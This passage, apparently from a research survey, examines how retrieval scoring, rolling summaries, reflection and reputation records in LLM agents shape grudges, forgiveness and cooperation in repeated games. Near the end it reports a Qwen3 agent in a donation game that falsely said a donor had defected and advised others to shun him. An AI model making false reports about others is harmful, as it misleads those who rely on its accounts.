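Suppose a partner betrayed an agent 200 hours ago and did it several routine favours 20 hours ago. The model rated the betrayal 9 and each favour 2, and all of these memories are equally relevant to the present decision. If we divide importance by 10 and leave out relevance, the scores are:

betrayal: 0.995^200 + 0.9 = 0.37 + 0.9 = 1.27

each favour: 0.995^20 + 0.2 = 0.90 + 0.2 = 1.10

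The betrayal ranks first even though it is ten times as old as the favours. It would rank above favours from 20 hours ago until it was about 317 hours old.

Park and colleagues use min-max scaling rather than dividing by 10. The lowest value among the memories becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the others fall in between. A memory's score therefore depends on what else is in the store. In the table, the extra memories are unrelated to this partner, and relevance is again equal for all memories.

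| Scaling and contents of the store | Betrayal | Each favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance divided by 10, no other scaling | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| Min-max, only the betrayal and the favours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Min-max, plus two events from this hour, rated 1 and 10 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Min-max, plus those two and an event from 400 hours ago, rated 5 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

With the paper's own scaling, the betrayal can rank above, below or level with the favours. In the third row, it is the oldest memory in the store, so its recency score is 0. Adding an older memory raises that score to 0.27, which is enough to rank the betrayal above the favours again.

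Scaling also makes the decay factor less informative than it looks. Park and colleagues ran their town for two game days. Over those 48 hours, recency falls only from 1 to 0.79, but min-max scaling stretches that difference to the full range from 0 to 1. It stretches relevance in the same way. If the similarities in a store run from 0.70 to 0.75, the closest match scores a full point more than the most distant one. That gap is larger than the one between a betrayal rated 9 and a favour rated 2.

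A high rank matters most when the prompt has room for only a few memories. Suppose there are 50 favours and one betrayal, and the program uses the first version of the score to fetch five memories. The agent reads about the betrayal and four favours. Under Rule B, the agent defects when at least 20% of the record it sees is defection, so it would punish a partner who had behaved well 50 times out of 51. If the program fetched ten memories, the betrayal would be 10% of the record and the agent would cooperate.

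The ratings in this example are invented, and the formula does not treat bad events differently from good ones. A model could rate a generous rescue as highly as a betrayal. In a laboratory game, it might give every record of moves the same rating, and importance would then have no effect on the ranking. The rating also stays fixed after the program stores the memory. If the partner later apologizes, or the agent learns that the defection was an accident, the betrayal keeps its rating of 9. The apology is stored as a separate memory, which must rank high enough on its own to be included in the prompt.

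### How recalling a betrayal keeps it fresh

Park and colleagues measure recency from the last retrieval, as do the deletion schedules in the previous section, but here recency affects a memory's rank. Suppose the agent meets its partner every 20 hours and the program retrieves the betrayal each time. Under the first version of the score, the betrayal gets 0.90 for recency and 1.80 in total at every meeting, however long ago it happened. A favour the partner did a moment ago scores only 1.20, so no number of new favours can push the betrayal out of first place.

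If the program measured a memory's age from the event itself, the betrayal's score would fall to 1.03 after 400 hours, and it would rank below favours from 20 hours ago. An experimenter could therefore remove this kind of lasting grudge by changing which of the two stored times the program uses, without changing the model.

The reset also means that two agents with the same history can read different records. For example, a chance conversation might cause one agent's program to retrieve the betrayal 300 hours after it happened, while the other's never does. At 400 hours, the betrayal scores 1.51 for the first agent and 1.03 for the second. If the program fetches five memories and there are at least five favours from 20 hours ago, only the first agent reads about the betrayal. In the notation used earlier, M then depends on h and, unlike with a plain history window, on what the program has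 already retrieved.

Whether the first agent would defect depends on the model. Liu and colleagues' experiments with invented histories make defection plausible, since several models cooperated less as more defections appeared in the history they were given. But those defections were recent and numerous, and nobody has measured the effect of a single old defection that is retrieved repeatedly.

### The latest events, the same situation or the same partner

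A program can also choose memories by just one criterion. Suppose Ben asks an agent for a loan. He failed to repay a loan 200 hours ago and has helped the agent twice since. The agent has also lent money to Ana, who repaid it, and to Cy, who didn't. It has had several everyday dealings with both Ana and Cy today. The program can fetch three memories.

| Rule | Memories in the prompt | What the agent can do |
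| --- | --- | --- |
| Most recent | Three of today's dealings with Ana and Cy | Treat Ben as a stranger |
| Most similar situation | The loans to Ben, Ana and Cy | Judge how risky loans are, and perhaps hold Cy's default against Ben |
| Same partner | Ben's default and his two favours | Weigh Ben's own record |

With only one partner, retrieving the most recent events is the same as using a history window, so this retrieval rule has the most evidence about cooperation. Besides the sweeps described earlier, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) compared a ten-round window with the full history in 100-round games. Llama 2 shifted to steady defection within about ten rounds under both. It defected until the end with the ten-round window, but with the full history it soon began cooperating again and cooperated fully after round 50. The longer record raised cooperation, the opposite of the memory curse.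 But *Nicer Than Humans* treats steady defection as the expected outcome in these games and the recovery as a bias of the model, so this isn't a clear case of sensible forgiveness. Window length didn't change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), eight agents fish a shared lake for up to six months, and the game ends early if too few fish remain. The program gives each agent ten memories, chosen by how recent they are and by the current phase of the month, such as voting or fishing.

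Faulkner and colleagues print the ten memories of an agent called Julia in the last month of one run. Nine concern the group's agreements and values, such as a limit of five tons each, and the tenth gives the amount of fish in the lake. Three are exact repeats of others, so Julia has only seven different memories. None of them records how much anyone caught. The prompt also includes the latest harvest information, so Julia could still react to a member who overfished last month. She could hardly respond to overfishing in an earlier month unless one of the ten memories was a complaint about it. This group was doing well, though, and perhaps nobody had overfished.

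In the study, groups that elected a leader cooperated better than groups without one, catching 55.4% more fish in total and making the fish stock last 128.6% longer. But all the groups used the same retrieval rule, so these gains are evidence about leadership, not retrieval. Repeatedly rereading the agreed limit may help a group keep to it, but testing that would require comparing groups with different retrieval rules.

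Fetching by similarity is standard in systems that search large stores of text. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) gives each player in a repeated game its own searchable store, and tunes the embeddings to favour past interactions that suit the player's current task and role. Separate stores don't by themselves keep a player's memories of different partners apart, so a search for "loan" could still return Cy's default when Ben asks for one.

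*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) combines three criteria to choose which past lessons seven agents retrieve in a strategy game. Similarity to the present situation has a weight of 0.5, recency 0.3 and confidence 0.2. Similarity is the number of features that two situations share, divided by the number found in either. If every criterion runs from 0 to 1, an old lesson from an identical situation outranks a new one from a completely different situation, 0.5 to 0.3, when confidence is equal. The program retrieves up to eight lessons, with at most two from any one past game. The researchers introduced this cap for diversity, but it would also keep a single disastrous game from filling an agent's whole prompt.

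Hishiki and colleagues retrieved past encounters by partner, so their agents could recognize a partner who had defected earlier. A single list of the ten latest encounters would have covered fewer than three steps, since agents with one round of history had 3.8 neighbours on average. With such a list, agents would not have recognized a defector who left and came back later.

Cooperation collapsed in this simulation as the record of each partner grew, but every version with a record retrieved it by partner, so the collapse can't be attributed to that retrieval rule. The main contrary evidence is also weaker now. It came from Gemma 3:4b, where more history raised cooperation, but a revised version of the paper leaves out those results pending further validation.

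### Memories of conflict in PsychoAgent

Searching by similarity can miss an important event if the agent's memory describes it in different words. Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *PsychoAgent* by storing each significant event twice, as a factual record and as an emotional interpretation with a salience value between 0 and 1. The program retrieves the ten factual memories most similar to the situation and, from the 30 most similar emotional memories, the ten with the highest salience.

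The researchers tested the design in three written scenarios: a family quarrel over an unpaid bill, a dispute at work and a betrayal by a friend. Each scenario had 36 emotional memories, ten of which they had marked in advance as critical to the conflict. Two comparison designs chose memories by similarity alone, and every design put 20 memories in the prompt. Five people then rated the replies without knowing which design had produced them.

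| Design | Critical memories recalled | Average rating out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity, then salience | 93% | 4.76 |
| Similarity only, two stores | 50% | 4.62 |
| Similarity only, one merged store | 67% | 4.60 |

Much of the apparently large gain in recall is built into the materials. The researchers assigned both the salience values and the "critical" labels, and the two nearly coincide. In the family scenario, the ten critical memories are the ten with the highest salience, and in each of the other scenarios, nine of the ten are. A program that sorted all 36 memories by salience alone would recall ten, nine and nine of the critical ones, the same as the published results. The differences in the human ratings were not statistically significant.

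Sorting by salience leaves out the memories that matter more for forgiveness. In the betrayal scenario, Maya's friend Zoe has revealed her confidential plan to apply for a fellowship. The one critical memory that misses the top ten is of a sincere apology that once repaired an important friendship. A memory of expecting betrayal takes its place. Memories of Zoe bringing meals during a family illness and defending Maya from unfair criticism also miss the top ten. In the work scenario, the critical memory that drops out is of a manager who changed his mind after seeing evidence. The researchers set the salience values themselves, so these examples don't show how a model would rate such events. They do show that a program can retrieve memories of conflict very well while leaving out the best evidence that a conflict can be settled.

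Salience can change later, unlike the importance ratings in *Generative Agents*. In a separate family simulation, run once as an illustration, the average salience of one character's negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52 after a prompt to reflect on the conflict, while her partner's fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Amanlou and colleagues also recommend limiting how often a program may retrieve the same memory, to avoid "rumination-like repetition". This would stop the cycle where recalling a betrayal makes it more likely to be recalled again.

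Neither the recall scores nor the ratings measure cooperation. The raters judged qualities such as naturalness and consistency with the character, and each scenario asked for a single response. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. It tests a version of the simulated town that stores an emotion with each memory. Models acting as judges gave this version roughly double the scores for emotional continuity, which is how coherent an agent's feelings stay from one meeting to the next. But an agent that stays angry after its partner has made amends could also score well on emotional continuity.

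### Changing only the retrieval rule

No published experiment appears to have changed only the retrieval rule in a social dilemma. *PsychoAgent* comes closest in method, because two of its designs differ only in how the program picks the emotional memories, but it doesn't include a game. The commons study does, but it uses only one retrieval rule.

One experiment could combine the two. An agent would play several scripted partners in turn, one of whom defects once early on and then always cooperates. Each version of the program would retrieve ten memories, chosen by recency, similarity, partner, or the *Generative Agents* score with and without the reset. The program would also record which memories it retrieved before each decision, to show whether an agent had forgiven the defection or only failed to retrieve it. An agent that had only failed to retrieve it might retaliate again under a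 different retrieval rule.

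## Summaries: what compression does to a record of conflict

Summarization can permanently remove details from an agent's memory, because the program usually replaces the old record with the summary. If the model leaves a partner's apology out of the summary, the agent can't look it up later. By contrast, when a retrieval rule skips a memory, the memory stays in the store and a later search may still find it.

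### How rolling summarization works

A program summarizes when the record outgrows a budget. It sends the model the old text, asks for a shorter version, and puts that version in the prompt instead of the original. When the prompt fills up again, the model writes another summary, partly from its earlier one. As *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains, each summary is then both the agent's only record of the events it covers and part of the input to the next summary.

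The model writes each new summary from the previous summary and the history added since then. Earlier events can reach the new summary only through the previous one, so a detail that one summary omits stays missing from later ones unless the model happens to guess it.

Developers call this compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version in which Claude writes a summary once the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens, and the interface drops every earlier message. The default prompt is to write down anything helpful for continuing the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but developers can replace it with their own. In the newer version, described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, they can also choose when to compact and keep the latest turns word for word.

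OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, uses a similar prompt, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), to request progress and key decisions, important context, constraints, user preferences, remaining steps and critical data. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents summarize the same way. Codex also warns its users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

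These prompts suit a long programming task. Neither contains an instruction to record how a partner has behaved, who started a conflict or whether anyone apologized, though a model could include such facts as "important context".

Researchers can't always check what a summary kept. OpenAI offers developers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item, which people aren't meant to read. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, lets users choose the type of compaction, so two teams could run the same test on the same model but leave it with different memories.

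A plain laboratory game would rarely reach Anthropic's default threshold. At 20 tokens a round, 500 rounds take only 10,000. But if the agents exchange messages and the program keeps their reasoning, a round might take 1,000 tokens, and the first summary would come after about 150 rounds. Simulated societies also compress what their agents remember. In *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an online society with tens of thousands of agents, each agent consolidates short-term records into a long-term memory and a profile of itself.

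Longer histories lose more detail when summarized. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that across four models, summary length hardly changed with the length of the input or the wording of the prompt. If a model always writes about 2,000 tokens, it shortens a 16,000-token history to an eighth of its length and a 96,000-token history to a forty-eighth.

### Twenty rounds in three summaries

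In this invented example, two agents play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and can send each other short messages. They cooperate in rounds 1 to 5. In round 6, Player 2 defects by accident and immediately apologizes. Our agent, Player 1, defects in round 7 while Player 2 cooperates. Both defect in round 8 and cooperate from round 9 to round 20. In total, each player defects twice and cooperates 18 times.

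The program has our agent write a summary of about the same length after rounds 8, 14 and 20, and discards the moves.

| After round | Our agent's summary | What has dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | We cooperated for five rounds. Player 2 then defected, apologized and said it was a mistake. I defected twice in response, and Player 2 defected once more. | Player 2's cooperation in round 7, while our agent was punishing it |
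| 14 | Player 2 defected twice early on, claiming the first was a mistake. I retaliated. We have cooperated since. | The apology, how often Player 2 has cooperated, and the fact that its second defection came after our agent's retaliation |
| 20 | Player 2 betrayed me twice early on. Things are calm now, but I should be careful. | The accident and our agent's own defections, and with them any way to tell who defected first |

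Each summary is a fairly reasonable shortening of the one before. The second contains nothing false, although "claiming" casts doubt on Player 2's explanation. The third describes an accident as a betrayal, and our agent no longer has anything to check it against.

An agent with the full record would see that Player 2 defected in 10% of rounds. Under Rule B, which allows cooperation when the defection rate is below 20%, it would cooperate in round 21. Our agent can't calculate that rate because its summary gives the number of betrayals but not the number of rounds. An agent with a ten-round history window would see only cooperation. The summary therefore retains the conflict for longer than the window does, but omits the facts that made it easy to forgive.

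More summaries mean more chances to lose a detail. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 73% chance of surviving three successive summaries and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

### The other player's version

Player 2's agent summarizes the same 20 rounds from its own side.

| After round | Player 2's summary |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | After five good rounds I defected by accident and apologized. Player 1 defected anyway, and then we both defected. |
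| 14 | Player 1 ignored my apology and defected twice. We have cooperated since. |
| 20 | Player 1 punishes honest mistakes and ignores apologies. I need to protect myself. |

By round 21, in each agent's summary, the other is the only offender. The two agents may have identical weights, and an exact transcript would have given them the same list of moves. But a model playing each side wrote that side's summary, so M(h), in the earlier notation, now differs between the players.

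Suppose our agent now defects by accident in round 21. Player 2's summary contains no sign that Player 1 makes mistakes, so Player 2 may well retaliate. Our agent would read that as a third betrayal, and the conflict could restart after 12 straight rounds of cooperation.

An experimenter could test this by giving each agent the other's summary before round 21, with the names switched so that each reads that it was the injured party. If the agents' willingness to cooperate also switched, the difference came from the text. The program could also write one neutral summary for both agents, so that their histories would not diverge.

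### What models change when they retell a story

The example assumes that a model will keep the defections and drop the excuses. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested what a model keeps in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT a story, asked for a shorter version, and then had it shorten its own output, for three steps in all. They ran this chain five times in each of five experiments, using material from earlier studies of people.

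One story follows a girl flying to Australia and mixes pleasant events, such as a move to business class, with unpleasant ones, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative details than of the positive ones. The story also has ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who could be helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved these negatively. In other experiments, it favoured social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, by about 32 points, and product warnings over other product statements by about 52 points.

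A defection is negative, social and somewhat threatening, and an accidental one is also ambiguous. These results therefore suggest that a summary will tend to keep the defections but omit that one was an accident. However, the results come from one very old model, a single prompt and a handful of stories. A summary of a game may also have a sensible reason to keep defections, since 18 rounds of cooperation can be described in one clause but two exceptions need more explanation.

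Most of the change came in the first step, and the story stayed broadly the same after that. This suggests that my 90% calculation is too pessimistic about later summaries when the model has nothing new to add. But a rolling summary adds new rounds each time, and these can push out old details at any step.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of models and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Over repeated retellings, these properties drifted towards particular values, called "attractors". Toxicity had stronger attractors than length. The tone of a repeatedly summarized conflict might therefore depend on the model's tendencies as well as on what the players did. An attractor could make an account either milder or more hostile, so the finding doesn't predict more retaliation.

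Summaries can also state a claim more broadly than the evidence supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this with scientific texts in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, which covered 4,900 summaries according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models. They also found that newer models tended to do worse. With that odds ratio, if people overgeneralized in 10% of summaries, the models would do so in about 35%, rather than 48.5%.

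In a record of conflict, the same error would turn "Player 2 defected in round 6" into "Player 2 defects", which presents an event that becomes less relevant with time as a permanent trait. The same odds can't be assumed in a game. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*, the texts were mostly medical, the researchers tried few prompts, and experts wrote the human summaries.

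Asking for accuracy doesn't reliably help. In the science summaries, a prompt that asked for accuracy made overgeneralization about twice as likely. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a chain of 15 agents who passed on a message in their own words. When the researchers removed an instruction to keep the substance "as accurate as possible", the messages lost their original meaning faster. They found no significant difference between agents without that instruction and agents told to be inaccurate, but the result was close to the usual cutoff for significance, so a difference may exist.

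The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. *The PIMMUR Principles* used cosine similarity, which would probably be high between "Player 2 defected once" and "Player 2 defects". An instruction to be accurate could keep a summary close to the original in general meaning without preventing it from describing one act as a habit.

Lam and colleagues call the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarization "semantic drift". Their framework would check new memories for consistency and anchor them to trusted facts, but they haven't tested whether this keeps a record of conflict accurate.

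### When memories contradict each other

If our agent later heard Player 2's version of the quarrel, it would have two conflicting accounts. To handle them sensibly, it would need to remember both and who gave each. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested whether memory systems preserve such disagreements. Their benchmark, TANGLE, covers assistants rather than games, and it uses "conflict" to mean a contradiction between memories about a user. It has 541 cases with no single right answer, involving preferences that depend on context, habits that keep changing, and sources that contradict each other.

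Five models answered the same questions using either a complete, curated set of memories or memories that a memory system had extracted from a long series of conversations. The table shows how often each system's output preserved the whole disagreement.

| Memory system | Disagreement fully preserved |
| --- | --- |
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

The systems often kept facts on the right topic but lost the time, context or source that showed how the facts were related. If a system kept one source's claim but lost the conflicting one, the model could give a coherent answer with no sign of disagreement. The equivalent in our game is a memory that keeps Player 2's defection but loses its explanation.

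When the models received the whole disagreement, they detected and diagnosed it about equally well regardless of which memory system supplied it. This is good evidence that memory design can determine whether an agent detects that a question is unresolved. It is weaker evidence about rolling summaries, because the benchmark tested complete memory systems, which could fail either by never storing a fact or by not returning it.

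Even when given every memory, the best model averaged less than 15 points out of 20. The models did worst on habits that keep changing. They recounted the history faithfully, scoring about 3.5 out of 4, but scored only about 1 or less for matching their confidence to the evidence. An agent might make a similar mistake with a partner who swings between cooperation and defection, describing the swings correctly but wrongly assuming that the latest phase will last.

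### How a summary could help agents make peace

These retelling and memory experiments show that models change a record when they shorten it, but none of them had agents play a social dilemma. Liu and colleagues' experiments with invented histories show that changing a record can greatly change cooperation. Neither group of experiments tested an agent that summarizes its own game and then continues playing from the summary, so together they don't establish whether summaries raise or lower cooperation.

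Summaries could well raise cooperation. Liu and colleagues attribute the memory curse to old defections that stay in the prompt, and a summary can remove them. Our agent's last summary could have read: "After a mistake and a short quarrel early on, we have cooperated for 12 rounds." This version also omits the apology and the number of defections, but it gives both players a reason to overlook the next slip. Whether a summary helps or harms cooperation depends on which details it omits.

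Some evidence suggests that summaries help agents use their memories. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Multi-agent Social Simulation Framework*, tested agents playing characters from film and television scripts. Before answering, the model listed what it needed to know and extracted the answers from retrieved memories. With this step, accuracy on questions about the character rose from 79% to 91%, and the memory score, based on how often GPT-4 ranked the agent's answer first, rose from 25.6 to 43.9. The gain in predicting the character's reactions was only about three points.

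This design avoids the main danger of rolling summarization, because the original memories stay in the store. A poor summary can spoil one decision, but the next summary starts again from the originals.

TANGLE also gives some evidence that removing noise helps. Yang and colleagues found a small but consistent drop in the average score when they added six memories that were on the same topic but irrelevant to the disagreement. The score fell from about 13.3 to about 12.6 out of 20 according to one AI judge, and by slightly more according to the other.

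Rolling summaries also do well on long tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), two models with million-token context windows performed about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Saving the full earlier text to a file didn't consistently improve on the default summary. So the models seem to keep what they need to finish a task. But the same paper cites earlier findings that constraints set by the user often don't survive compaction. An apology is probably at similar risk of being lost, because the agent can keep playing without it.

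*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes how to measure such losses by planting side constraints in a conversation and checking whether the model still follows them after compaction. Researchers could similarly plant an apology in a game, then check whether the summary still includes it and whether the agent forgives.

A conciliatory summary also has a drawback when the partner defects on purpose. "Player 2 has mostly cooperated" is true of a partner who defects in every tenth round, and once the program has discarded the moves, the agent can't discover the pattern.

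## Reflection: from incidents to general beliefs about others

By the end of the 20-round example, Player 2's summary had become a description of Player 1 as someone who "punishes honest mistakes and ignores apologies". Some programs have the model write such general conclusions on purpose, in a step called reflection, and store them as new memories. The original events usually stay in the store, but the prompt can now include a conclusion instead of the events behind it.

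### The procedure in *Generative Agents*

Park and colleagues added reflection to their simulated town because agents with only raw memories generalized poorly. When a user asked Klaus, a student, whom he would spend an hour with, Klaus without reflection picked Wolfgang, a neighbour he met often but only in passing. With reflection, he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The program adds up the importance ratings of the agent's latest events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150, which happened two or three times a day in the town. It then shows the model the agent's 100 most recent memories, and the model writes the three most salient high-level questions that can be answered from them, such as "What is the relationship between Klaus Mueller and Maria Lopez?"

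Next, the program uses each question as a search query to retrieve matching memories, including earlier reflections. The model writes five insights from these memories and cites the ones that support each insight. The program stores the insights in the same list as the raw events, with pointers to the cited memories. Because later reflections can draw on earlier ones, the reflections form a tree that gets more abstract towards the top.

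A single betrayal doesn't trigger a reflection by itself, since a rating of 9 adds only 9 points towards the 150-point threshold. But agents reflect more often during dramatic periods, because they pass the threshold after 17 events rated 9, compared with 76 events rated 2. If a model gives quarrels high ratings, agents who are quarrelling will draw conclusions about each other more often than agents who are getting on.

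Park and colleagues tested reflection by having 100 people rank agents' interview answers by how believable they were. The full system scored 29.89 on a skill rating like the one used for chess players, and 26.88 without access to reflections. This shows that reflection makes agents more convincing, but the test didn't measure cooperation. The agents also had reflections throughout the two days they lived through before the interview, and lost access to them only for the interview itself. To test how reflection affects cooperation, agents would have to play the whole game without it, because earlier conclusions affect the moves that later enter the record.

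### When a conclusion competes with its evidence

The program scores reflections like other memories. In the retrieval example, a betrayal from 200 hours ago scored 1.27, and routine favours from 20 hours ago scored 1.10 each. Suppose the agent also reflected 20 hours ago and concluded "My partner is unreliable", which the model rated 6 for importance. That conclusion scores 0.90 + 0.6 = 1.50, so it ranks above the betrayal and the favours.

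If the program retrieved the betrayal while reflecting, it also reset the betrayal's recency, which raises the betrayal's score to 1.80. The betrayal and the conclusion drawn from it now hold the top two places. An agent following Rule B cooperated when only one of its ten memories was bad. If it now counts the conclusion as a second bad memory, it reaches the 20% threshold and defects, although its partner has done nothing new.

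This example leaves out relevance, which probably favours the conclusion further. When an agent in the town decides how to react to someone, the program searches for memories about their relationship. A general statement about the partner is likely to match that query better than a record of one unpaid loan. The pointers could partly fix this, since a program could follow them and print the evidence next to the conclusion. The agent would then see that "unreliable" rested on a single event.

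The program may have deleted the evidence, though. *Generative Agents* keeps every memory, in what *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* calls an append-only log, but other programs delete old ones. The exponential schedule described earlier, for example, deletes a memory 67 rounds after its last use. If a partner defects in round 6, the program might retrieve that memory for the last time in round 50, when the agent reflects on it. After that, the program retrieves only the conclusion, so it deletes the memory of the defection after round 117 but keeps the conclusion for as long as it keeps retrieving it.

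### Nine cooperations and one defection

Suppose a partner has cooperated nine times and defected once. An agent that keeps these counts can estimate how likely the partner is to cooperate next time. If the agent starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it initially considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after c cooperations in n meetings it expects cooperation with probability

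(c + 1) / (n + 2)

Here that is 10/12, or 83%.

The model might instead store the label "unreliable", which could describe both a partner who defected one time in ten and a partner who defected nine times in ten. The counts give the second partner a 2/12, or 17%, chance of cooperating. An agent that reads only the label can't tell these partners apart. It also can't work out how much to change its mind after new evidence, because the label contains no numbers to update. With the counts, ten more cooperations would raise the first partner's estimate to 20/22, or 91%.

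Those ten cooperations can only happen if the agent and its partner keep meeting. If the label leads the agent to avoid its partner, it gets no evidence that could correct the label. Mistakes in the partner's favour are easier to correct, because an agent that wrongly trusts someone keeps dealing with them and eventually finds out. Undeserved bad labels can therefore accumulate even if the model is equally likely to err in either direction.

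Keeping counts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the table, every partner cooperates 90% of the time, at random. One agent labels a partner unreliable after any defection and never meets them again. The other keeps counts and drops a partner only when their estimated cooperation rate falls below 50%, meaning they have defected more often than cooperated.

| Possible meetings | Partners dropped by the agent with labels | Partners dropped by the agent with counts |
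| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 11% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

The agent with counts loses nearly all of its partners at the first meeting, when a single defection lowers its estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. It could avoid most of these losses by giving every new partner a few meetings before judging them. The agent with labels would instead need to revisit partners it has already dropped.

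### A game where two models needed reflection

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, report a case in which reflection seems to have supported cooperation. They built a system called ALIGN and tested it in a donation game, where a donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. Nine agents took turns as donor and recipient, and no pair met twice, so no agent could reward or punish a partner later. After each decision, the recipient posted a message about the donor to a public log, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent also reflected on how to maximize its own long-term payoff, and the program added the reflection to the agent's private memory.

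The table gives the cooperation rate in percent for the game without gossip, the full system, and the system without its reflection module.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip and reflection | Gossip, no reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0 | 94 | 99 |
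| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 100 |

Without reflection, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 never donated, while o4-mini and DeepSeek in thinking mode donated almost every time, as before. The results for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 suggest that reflection does more than create grudges. It could also give an agent a reason to keep donating, which the agent reads before its next decision. In one reflection, for example, o4-mini reasoned that defecting would save 1 point now but lose it later donations of about 5 points each.

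But reflection clearly raised cooperation in only two of the eight models. Gemini's cooperation rate was 60% with reflection and 98% without it, although the 60% has a standard error of 22 points. The rate also rose to 91% when Zhu and colleagues instead removed a passage of game theory from the prompt, so the full system's lower rate may be due to chance. Gossip mattered far more than reflection, since six of the eight models never donated without gossip.

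Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with strong reasoning don't need reflection, while weaker ones need it to avoid constant defection. Their results don't fit this conclusion well, because GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick cooperated almost every time without reflection. They class both as chat models, and class Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 as reasoning models.

It's also unclear how much of the collapse came from losing stored reflections. Without the module, no agent cooperated even on the first decision of each game, when agents in both versions had no reflections in memory. Perhaps the first donors defected in both versions and reflection helped the group recover, or perhaps removing the module also removed some of the model's reasoning at the moment of decision. Zhu and colleagues write that agents without the module acted only on current observations and the message history, so these agents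 may also have lost the private record of their own past rounds.

These reflections were also mostly about strategy rather than character. They resemble the ones in an earlier system called Reflexion. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* explains that in Reflexion, the model writes a post-mortem of its last attempt, and the program adds it to the prompt for the next. A lesson such as "a good reputation pays" encourages cooperation with every partner, while "Ben is unreliable" discourages cooperation with one. Because no pair met twice, the game couldn't show whether reflection makes an agent hold a grudge against a returning partner.

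### Systems that store a judgement of each partner

Some programs require the model to reflect on its partners rather than letting it choose the subject. In RepuNet, which Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) present in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), each agent stores a reputation for every agent it meets or hears about. The reputation includes a written judgement, for example that James is too self-centred, and a score from −1 to 1. After each encounter, the model writes a new reputation based on the previous one and the latest events. The agent then decides whether to keep the other as a possible partner. Agents also gossip, and listeners update their own judgements in response.

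Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme, and an investment game. The table shows the percentage cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
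| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

The paper's text puts cooperation without reputations "below 20%", but this is true only when agents also lack gossip. Even so, storing explicit judgements made a large difference in all three games. Agents with neither reputations nor gossip still had an ordinary memory of events, but they mostly defected.

The reason for the improvement is less certain, because the judgements affected both how agents behaved and whom they met. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt described half of the agents as self-interested and willing to gain at others' expense. If these agents played as often as the rest, they must have cooperated in at least 86% of their decisions for the average to reach 93%. If the others shut them out, they may have played less and counted for less in the average. Ren and colleagues report that cooperators formed tight clusters and isolated agents with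 low reputations, so some of the improvement may have come from agents avoiding defectors rather than from defectors cooperating more.

Like a label, a RepuNet judgement doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. A score of −0.6 could come from two meetings or two hundred, and old encounters influence a new judgement only through the previous one, as in a rolling summary. Ren and colleagues included gossip partly to keep reputations from going stale when two agents stop meeting. Removing it lowered cooperation by only two to four points in their results, but these figures don't show how often an agent with an unfairly bad reputation recovered, which is where gossip would be most useful.

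Gossip can spread errors as well as correct them. In one of Zhu and colleagues' games, a Qwen3 agent received a donation from Jack, falsely reported that he had defected, and advised the others not to cooperate with him. Because agents in that game took turns as donor, Jack could still earn better reports by donating again, but a partner whom everyone avoids can't repair its reputation this way.

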